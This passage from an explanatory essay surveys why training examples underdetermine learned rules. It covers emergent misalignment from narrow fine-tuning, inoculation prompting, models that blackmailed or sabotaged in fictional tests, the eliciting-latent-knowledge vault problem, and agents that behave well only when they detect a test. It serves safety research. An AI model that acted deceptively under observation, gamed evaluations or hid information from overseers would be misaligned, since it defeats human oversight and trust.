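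Both extremes may be misleading. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on ordinary tests of ability, which could account for part of its score. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, so the model may have been hard to change. The researchers also ran each combination only once.

### Why the broad rule wins

The broad rule is shorter to state in words, because "give bad advice" needs no exceptions, while the narrow rule has to add "but only about cars". Some evidence suggests that training also favors the broad rule. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* summarizes research that similarly describes the broad solution as more stable and a better fit to the training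 data.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models that fit the narrow data better were usually more misaligned elsewhere. The researchers then trained a model on risky financial advice with several step-size schedules, looking for a run that fit the data equally well but was less misaligned elsewhere. They found no meaningful example. Such a solution may still exist, since the schedules could all have led to similar solutions.

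Wang and colleagues analyzed the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it into separate features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models, and strengthening one produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

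This would explain why the broad rule is so easy to learn. A description is short in a language that already has a word for the thing described, and a model trained on the web seems to have something like a word for "villain". Fine-tuning only has to strengthen that concept, while "villain, but only about cars" needs an extra condition.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues produced about as much by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

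Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, question whether the model takes on a new character. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far 822 test prompts were from the training data in the original model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer with the best result.

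They also changed the format of the training data without changing the content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to answer length. A few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

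The two accounts are compatible if a villain feature exists and fine-tuning activates it most strongly for prompts that resemble the training data. In that case the models learn something between the narrow rule and "harm the user", and how broadly it applies depends on aspects of the examples that a teacher might consider irrelevant.

### Coding tasks with several readings

A request for a program can be as ambiguous as a set of demonstrations. One standard test task is to write a program that returns the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number, whole or decimal, while the task's author wanted the largest whole number.

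In one study, three models attempted 378 short Python tasks, in versions that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and two programs counted as the same if they gave the same output on every test input. On 50.3% to 73.0% of the rewritten tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs were the same, although a model that detected the ambiguity might be expected to write several different ones. On 23% to 55% of the rewritten tasks, all ten were both the same and wrong.

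Some of these "wrong" programs are reasonable readings of a bad description, particularly when the description contradicts itself. The more serious problem is that the user gets no warning. Some tools ask the user a question only when a model's programs disagree. In a simulation with GPT-4.1 mini, this method raised the success rate on ambiguous tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well short of the 76% the model achieved with the original descriptions. Sampling 25 programs instead of ten revealed more of the ambiguity, but the programs still all agreed on 24% to 62% of the rewritten tasks. Agreement among a model's answers shows that it strongly favors one reading, even though others may still be possible.

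### Data that separates the rules

Teachers can design the data to separate rules that would otherwise fit equally well. The main methods differ in what they rule out and in how much the teacher has to know:

| Design | What it rules out | What the teacher needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a correlation | Rules that use the accidental feature | Which feature to vary, and a way to vary it |
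| Contrasting pairs | Rules that miss the one change that matters | A small change that alters the right answer |
| Several environments | Rules whose reliability changes between environments | Enough environments, with labels showing where each example came from |
| Disagreeing models | Candidate rules that get the new labels wrong | Unlabeled situations in which the rules differ |
| Instructions during training | Nothing, but they make an unwanted trait less likely to spread | A description of the trait |
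| Stated reasons | Rules that conflict with the reason | The reason, in words the model can apply |

Moving the coin breaks a correlation. It works well when somebody has already thought of "go right" as a possible rival.

To make contrasting pairs, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked people to edit film reviews just enough to reverse the verdict. Programs trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, while programs trained on both did well on both. A pair is informative because everything the two examples share cancels out. For example, in Patel, Bou and colleagues' *Learning from Failures* (2025), a reward is a weighted sum of features, so preferring one text to another requires θ · (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻) ≥ 0, where θ is the list of weights, and *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the features of the better and worse text.

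Patel and colleagues emphasize pairs that the current reward misjudges or scores almost equally, and require a larger gap between the two scores. They prove that this shrinks the set of possible weights. But doubling every weight doubles every gap without changing which text scores higher, so requiring a larger gap doesn't by itself rule out any strict ranking. The benefit they found in experiments probably comes from focusing training on difficult cases.

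A learner trained in several environments can also look for features that predict the right answer equally well in all of them. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) study a model in which the learner combines features linearly. The learner is sure to rely only on the intended features if the environments differ enough and there are more of them than accidental features. With fewer environments, some combination of accidental features can also predict equally well in all of them.

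Suppose background brightness and camera height happen to point toward the right mug. In one kitchen they contribute 2 and 1 units of evidence, and in another 1 and 2, with equally noisy measurements. Neither feature is equally reliable in both kitchens, but their sum is 3 in each, so it looks as dependable as the mug's color. In a third kitchen, each feature contributes 1 unit, so the sum falls to 2 and no longer looks dependable. No other weighted combination of the two features is equally reliable in all three kitchens. For *d* accidental features, the learner chooses *d* weights and each environment imposes one equation on them, so excluding every such combination takes more than *d* environments. A camera image can have thousands of accidental features, and Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, for nonlinear learners, the method can fail badly in environments unlike the training ones.

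**Disagreeing models.** In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a network with several outputs that must all fit the labeled examples but disagree as much as possible on unlabeled ones. A person then labels a few of the cases where the outputs disagree, and the output that gets those right is kept, so the teacher doesn't have to guess which feature is accidental. In the kitchen example, one output might follow color and another position, and a photograph with the red mug on the right would decide between them. Unlike repeated sampling from one coding model, this training forces the outputs to differ. But somebody still has to collect the unlabeled photographs, and if the mugs never change places in them, the outputs may disagree only about something irrelevant.

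### Instructions that explain a trait away

Sometimes nearly every available example shows an unwanted trait along with the wanted one. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. But when every training example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered later questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to capitalize instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting.

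Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the one about unpopular tastes, and the models still learned their narrow tasks. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the trait, so training changes the model's general behavior less. For insecure code, an instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention the error did not. The same explanation may apply to insecure code written for educational purposes, which causes little misalignment. Another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), studied code written only to pass given tests. It suggests trying several instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that best brings out the unwanted behavior.

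Every example used in inoculation includes the instruction, so the examples don't determine what the model should do without it. Inoculation therefore relies on the model's existing tendency to treat instructions as conditions for behavior. That tendency is imperfect, and Tan and colleagues could still bring out misalignment with related prompts, such as "You write insecure code".

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) supply some of the missing evidence in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They paired a small set of examples that showed only the wanted trait with varied ordinary prompts, and used the inoculation instruction only for the rest. They repeated these clean examples, which were 5% of the data, until they made up 25% of training. In six setups, this suppressed the unwanted trait better than inoculation alone and, on average, preserved more of the wanted one. Inoculation with the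 same repeated examples worked less well, so the varied prompts mattered as well as the repetition.

When the teacher mistook a bad example for a clean one, the unwanted trait increased substantially, because the example showed the trait without any instruction to explain it. The opposite mistake did little harm, so leaving doubtful examples out of the clean set is safer.

### Reasons alongside demonstrations

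In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared training a model on good actions alone with training it on good actions and the reasons for them. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehavior in the tests only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant's answers also discussed its ethics and values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

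In another kind of example, a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test. The result depended heavily on the quality of the reasoning. Misbehavior was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's description of Claude's intended values.

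A refusal to blackmail someone fits "don't threaten people", "don't take risks" and "behave well in scenarios like this one". Stating the reason for the refusal helps show which rule is intended. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons, because the instructions that produced the better reasoning could also have improved the answers in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in other scenarios.

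de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried the idea on a much simpler behavior. They trained a small model to put its final answers to math questions in a box, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions:

| Training data | Boxed answers to other questions |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3% |
| Examples with "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
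| Examples with an unrelated sentence about the question belonging to a larger set | 62.5% |

The stated rule worked best, but an irrelevant sentence had more than half the effect, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences gave rates from 21.5% upward. We therefore can't attribute the whole gain from a stated reason to its meaning. Part of the effect seems to come from the model writing the sentence and then continuing consistently with it.

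Models can also learn unintended lessons from written reasoning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions. Even training on solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised one 14-billion-parameter model's score on difficult science questions from 44.1% to 53.0%, apparently because the model had learned to check its work and backtrack. Weaker models tended to copy the solutions' length but not their method. Training on long solutions to math problems also made models more likely to answer harmful requests, and in their reasoning they sometimes justified answering as "for educational purposes".

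### How far the theory of teaching applies

A teacher who wants to rule out each rival with one example has to know which rivals rank at or above the intended rule, and nobody can write down that ranking for a large network. Whatever the ranking, the theory predicts that examples on which two rules agree can't separate them, and the experiments support this. Thousands of levels with the coin at the end didn't teach agents to get the coin, but placing it elsewhere in a small share of levels corrected much of the failure. Similarly, Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment caused by 6,000 examples of insecure code.

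The theory is worse at predicting how many examples a network needs. It assumes that one contradicting example eliminates a rule, but the maze agents kept going to the corner after seeing many. It also assumes a fixed ranking of rules, but changing the format or answer length, or adding an irrelevant sentence, can change which rule a network learns. The theory implies that the order of examples doesn't matter, because the learner keeps every rule consistent with all of them. But de la Fuente and Conmy found that later training on ordinary, unrelated examples could erase a behavior the model had learned, while mixing such examples in from the start preserved it.

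Without a ranking, a teacher can train a network on some examples, test it in situations where plausible interpretations of them call for different behavior, and add examples wherever it goes wrong. This resembles Angluin's method of replacing equivalence queries with tests, and it has the same weakness, since the network may do well only on what the teacher thought to test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

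## Situations that nobody can demonstrate

Adding examples wherever a network goes wrong works only if the teacher can create the situation and tell what the right action is. Let *S* be the set of situations in which she can do both. If a rival rule *h* differs from *f* only outside *S*, even infinitely many demonstrations can't distinguish the two.

Gold's and Solomonoff's results don't help here, because Gold's learner eventually sees every permitted example and Solomonoff's sees the right answer after every prediction. Outside *S*, the learner never sees answers, so its behavior there depends entirely on *H* and on how it ranks the rules in *H*.

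A kitchen fire is outside *S* because it is dangerous to stage, but a good enough simulation might bring it into *S*. Other situations are harder to include, such as those where the teacher does not know the right answer or the learner can tell whether anyone is teaching or testing it.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what the security camera will show. The vault carries out plans whose predicted videos look good to people. But under some plans a thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

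To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must have worked out somewhere in its calculations that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on plans simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. Two very different reporters fit all of these examples:

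- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened. If a thief fools the camera in a way no person could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. People can't supply the right label for such a case, because they would be fooled too.

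Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. If people are sometimes sure of a wrong answer, their labels fit the human simulator and contradict the direct translator, so more data would favor the wrong reporter.

### Which reporter is simpler?

The human simulator has to model how people reason about everything in the scene. The direct translator only has to find the facts a question is about, so it seems simpler, especially if it answers just one kind of question.

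However, the length of the direct translator depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor describes the room atom by atom, the translator needs a rule for recognizing a diamond among the atoms. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how long such rules could become as predictors grow, while the human simulator stays the same length. A predictor trained on human writing might already have a model of human beliefs, in which case the human simulator would add little length.

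A similar pair of arguments applies to computing time. The direct translator might be faster because it can reuse the predictor's work, while the human simulator has to infer what happened from the video. But if the training questions require only easy inferences, the simulator's computing time stays fixed, and searching a huge predictor for the right facts could take longer. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less conclusive, because a well-designed set of hard questions might still favor the direct translator.

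### Proposed remedies

One way to enlarge *S* is to have someone secretly plan the tampering, because that person can label cases that would fool other people. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people more tricks, but the predictor may still rely on facts that neither the people nor their assistants have discovered.

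Other remedies change the ranking of the reporters. The first three in this table come from Christiano and colleagues. The others come from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which describe a contest that drew 197 proposed solutions.

| Remedy | Why it might favor the direct translator | Known counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize using late stages of the predictor's calculation | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera shows | A thief rigs the camera first, so what people will believe is settled before the theft |
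| Penalize reporters that work with many predictors | The translator depends on one predictor's internal details | A simulator checks for the expected predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other |
| Penalize inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator treats each case separately | A simulator gives whatever answers pass the consistency checks |
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The simulator's answers depend only on the plan and the video | A reporter uses the state as a source of random numbers |
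| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | True answers carry useful information | A reporter hides a code in its answers to questions nobody can check |
| Require similar internal states to give similar answers | The simulator's answer jumps when tampering becomes too quick to see | The predictor stores facts as sentences, and adding "not" reverses one |

These counterexamples show only that a remedy can fail. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that would work no matter how the predictor turned out, so one plausible failure was enough to reject a proposal. Several of the failures require a predictor far larger than any human model of the scene, or a reporter with an elaborate strategy that training may never find. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

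### Modeling what the evaluator believes

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré treat a person's feedback as a score for what she believes happened. Suppose she values a valid computer program at 3 points and a security hole at −5. She gives a valid program 3 points without noticing that it has a hole. A learner that detects the hole but doesn't account for her missing it will infer that holes are worth 0 points. If the learner does account for this, it will infer nothing about holes from her score. When she later notices a hole in another valid program and gives it −2, this learner can calculate that holes are worth −5 and correct the first program's score to −2.

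More generally, a behavior is a list of feature strengths, and its score is their weighted sum. The learner can work out the score of any behavior whose list is a weighted combination of the lists that people believed they saw. This overcomes the limit of *S* by restricting *H*. Every rule in *H* must penalize a hole equally whether or not anyone notices it, which excludes rules that penalize only noticed holes. If nobody ever notices a certain kind of flaw, though, its penalty usually remains unknown.

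In practice, no one can list all the features a person uses. Lang and Forré suggest representing what happened by the internal activity of a very capable model. To represent the person's beliefs, they would use either the same model, instructed to think like a typical evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of it. They haven't tested this. The method relies heavily on the imitation evaluator missing the same things as the real one. If it detects the hole that she missed, the learner will again assign no penalty to holes.

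### From easy cases to hard ones

People could also train a model only on easy cases, which they understand, and hope that it generalizes to hard ones. In Lang and Forré's theory, this works if the easy cases are varied enough for every hard case to be a weighted combination of them. Nobody can check that condition directly for a real model, so researchers have tested whether models generalize from easy cases to hard ones.

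The results are mixed. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker generalization. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of language models, then sorted each benchmark into ten levels. They trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on questions of similar difficulty and helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large, some models did worse than they had with no extra training.

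These results are only indirect evidence about the vault. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and difficulty for the models was largely unrelated to difficulty for people, so the hardest level probably included many questions that people could easily check. The experiment also measured whether models could find the right answer, while in the vault the predictor already has the information and the reporter may fail to pass it on.

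Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the vault problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared ways of getting correct answers from Llama 3.1 models without using correct labels for the task. One method used a probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. They trained the probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder questions.

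In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a math problem from two options. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen option, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation had a much smaller effect. In another test, the methods had to judge whether public statements were factually correct, but nearly all of their judgments matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. So these methods can pick up whatever is most prominent in a model's representation, which may be somebody's opinion instead of the truth.

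The number probe did better at detecting malicious computer commands. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it had an 87% chance of ranking a randomly chosen malicious sequence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one, compared with only 67% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, which might generalize differently.

They could detect these failures only because they had the correct answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that researchers can't directly measure how well training generalizes to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task. Experiments with known answers can show that a method is unreliable, but success in them is weaker evidence that the method is reliable on questions nobody can check.

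### Signs of a test

Sometimes people know exactly what the learner should do but can't observe whether it does so without changing the situation. Suppose a robot handles the good china carefully whenever someone is in the kitchen. The rules "always be careful" and "be careful when someone is watching" both fit everything that person can see. A hidden camera would show which rule the robot follows, unless the robot could detect it.

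Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states a theorem about this problem. The agent's policy can depend on the interaction so far and on a signal *z*, which carries some information about whether a test is under way. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The tester observes behavior in only finitely many possible interactions.
2. The hypothesis class includes policies that depend on *z*.
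3. Two policies in the class behave identically in every interaction the tester can observe, but differently in some others.

Therefore, no test based on those interactions can determine which of the two policies the agent has, because both policies give the same probability to every observable interaction, and so to every score or dataset the test could produce.

Nearly all of this follows from the definitions. Assuming that two policies agree on everything the tester can see already assumes that the tester can't distinguish them. The proof would also work without the signal, or with infinitely many observable interactions. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, and it fairly describes what passing a test leaves open, but it can't establish whether a real system has such a policy.

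Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to train a small language model to comply when its prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently when the signs were only implicit. This shows that such a policy can be taught deliberately, but it doesn't measure how often one arises unintentionally.

Testers can also remove many signs of a test. In another of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. Guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the layouts the agent meets later. An agent that takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails would pass every test. A tester who suspected this could remove some guardrails, just as moving the coin exposed the agents that only went right. The limit applies only to signs that the tester can't remove or imitate, such as evidence that the agent really controls a power station.

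Making tests more realistic reduces how much an agent's behavior can differ between tests and real use. If the agent's observations carry *I* nats of information about which setting it is in, the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2*I*). For example, if a yes-or-no clue correctly indicates the setting 55% of the time in both tests and real use, *I* is about 0.005 and the difference is at most ten percentage points. That limit is small enough for minor mistakes but not for a disastrous action. A sign that never appears in tests but appears in 1.4% of real situations carries about as much information, and an agent could do something disastrous whenever it saw that sign without ever doing so in a test. The two-environment test of a robot's reward avoids this problem only by assuming that the robot pursues the same reward in both environments.

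### Exceptions and general aims

When demonstrations fit several rules equally well, a learner can still choose between them by preferring simpler ones. "Always be careful with the china, except on unwatched Tuesdays" is longer than the intended rule because it adds a condition and a different action. A learner that halves a rule's weight for each extra bit in its description is therefore unlikely to adopt arbitrary exceptions like this.

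But a rival doesn't have to contain the intended rule. The human simulator follows one general rule, "say what a person would believe", which gives honest answers wherever people can check. Similarly, an agent might have an aim that it can achieve only if people keep trusting it, which would give it a reason to behave well whenever people were watching. This good behavior would follow from the aim and from general knowledge about people, so a description of the agent wouldn't need a list of good actions or an exception.

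The intended rule may still be simpler. "Do what these people want" can use the same knowledge about people, and it doesn't require working out whether anyone is watching. A penalty on computing time would strengthen that advantage. But what people want may take much longer to describe than "get the highest score."

There may also be many more unintended aims than intended ones. Suppose 1,000 unintended aims would all lead to good behavior under observation, and each takes ten more bits to describe than the intended rule. Each has about a thousandth of the intended rule's weight, but together they have about as much weight as it does. A learner that adopts the top-ranked rule would choose the intended one, while a learner that picks a rule at random in proportion to its weight would choose an unintended one about half the time.

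Nobody knows how a large network ranks such rules. The experiments with narrow fine-tuning suggest that networks often learn a broad rule rather than a narrow one with conditions. That makes arbitrary exceptions less likely, but it doesn't protect against an unintended general aim. Christiano and colleagues expect the remedy for a deceptive agent to resemble the remedy for a dishonest reporter, since in both cases training must favor an honest policy over a dishonest one that scores equally well.

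### Evidence from inside the model

Rules that produce the same behavior throughout *S* may do so by different calculations, so a model's internal workings could in principle distinguish them. In the vault example, the evidence would have to show that the reporter's answer depends on the predictor's information that the diamond is gone, not just that the predictor has this information. An investigator might test this by changing the predictor's internal record of the diamond while leaving the predicted video the same. This should change the direct translator's answer but not the human simulator's.

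The investigator would first have to find the record of where the diamond is. In the cases people can check, it matches a record of where people would believe the diamond is, so a probe trained on those cases could find either one, as Canavan and colleagues' results suggest. Staged thefts that fool some people but not the investigator would help, but they couldn't separate the truth from what the investigator believes.

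If an agent might behave differently in tests, the evidence would have to show that information about being tested doesn't change its choices in any way that matters. Finding and blocking one signal that it is being tested wouldn't show this, because the agent might use others. The Alignment Research Center notes that a program can deliberately obscure a calculation, which would defeat a search for familiar patterns. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robustly good behavior and not just to good behavior in tests.

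Showing that something is wrong would be easier. Suppose an investigator strengthened the robot's internal representation of an empty kitchen while someone was in the room. If the robot then began to handle the china carelessly, and equally large changes to unrelated representations had no such effect, that would be good evidence that it had not learned "always be careful".
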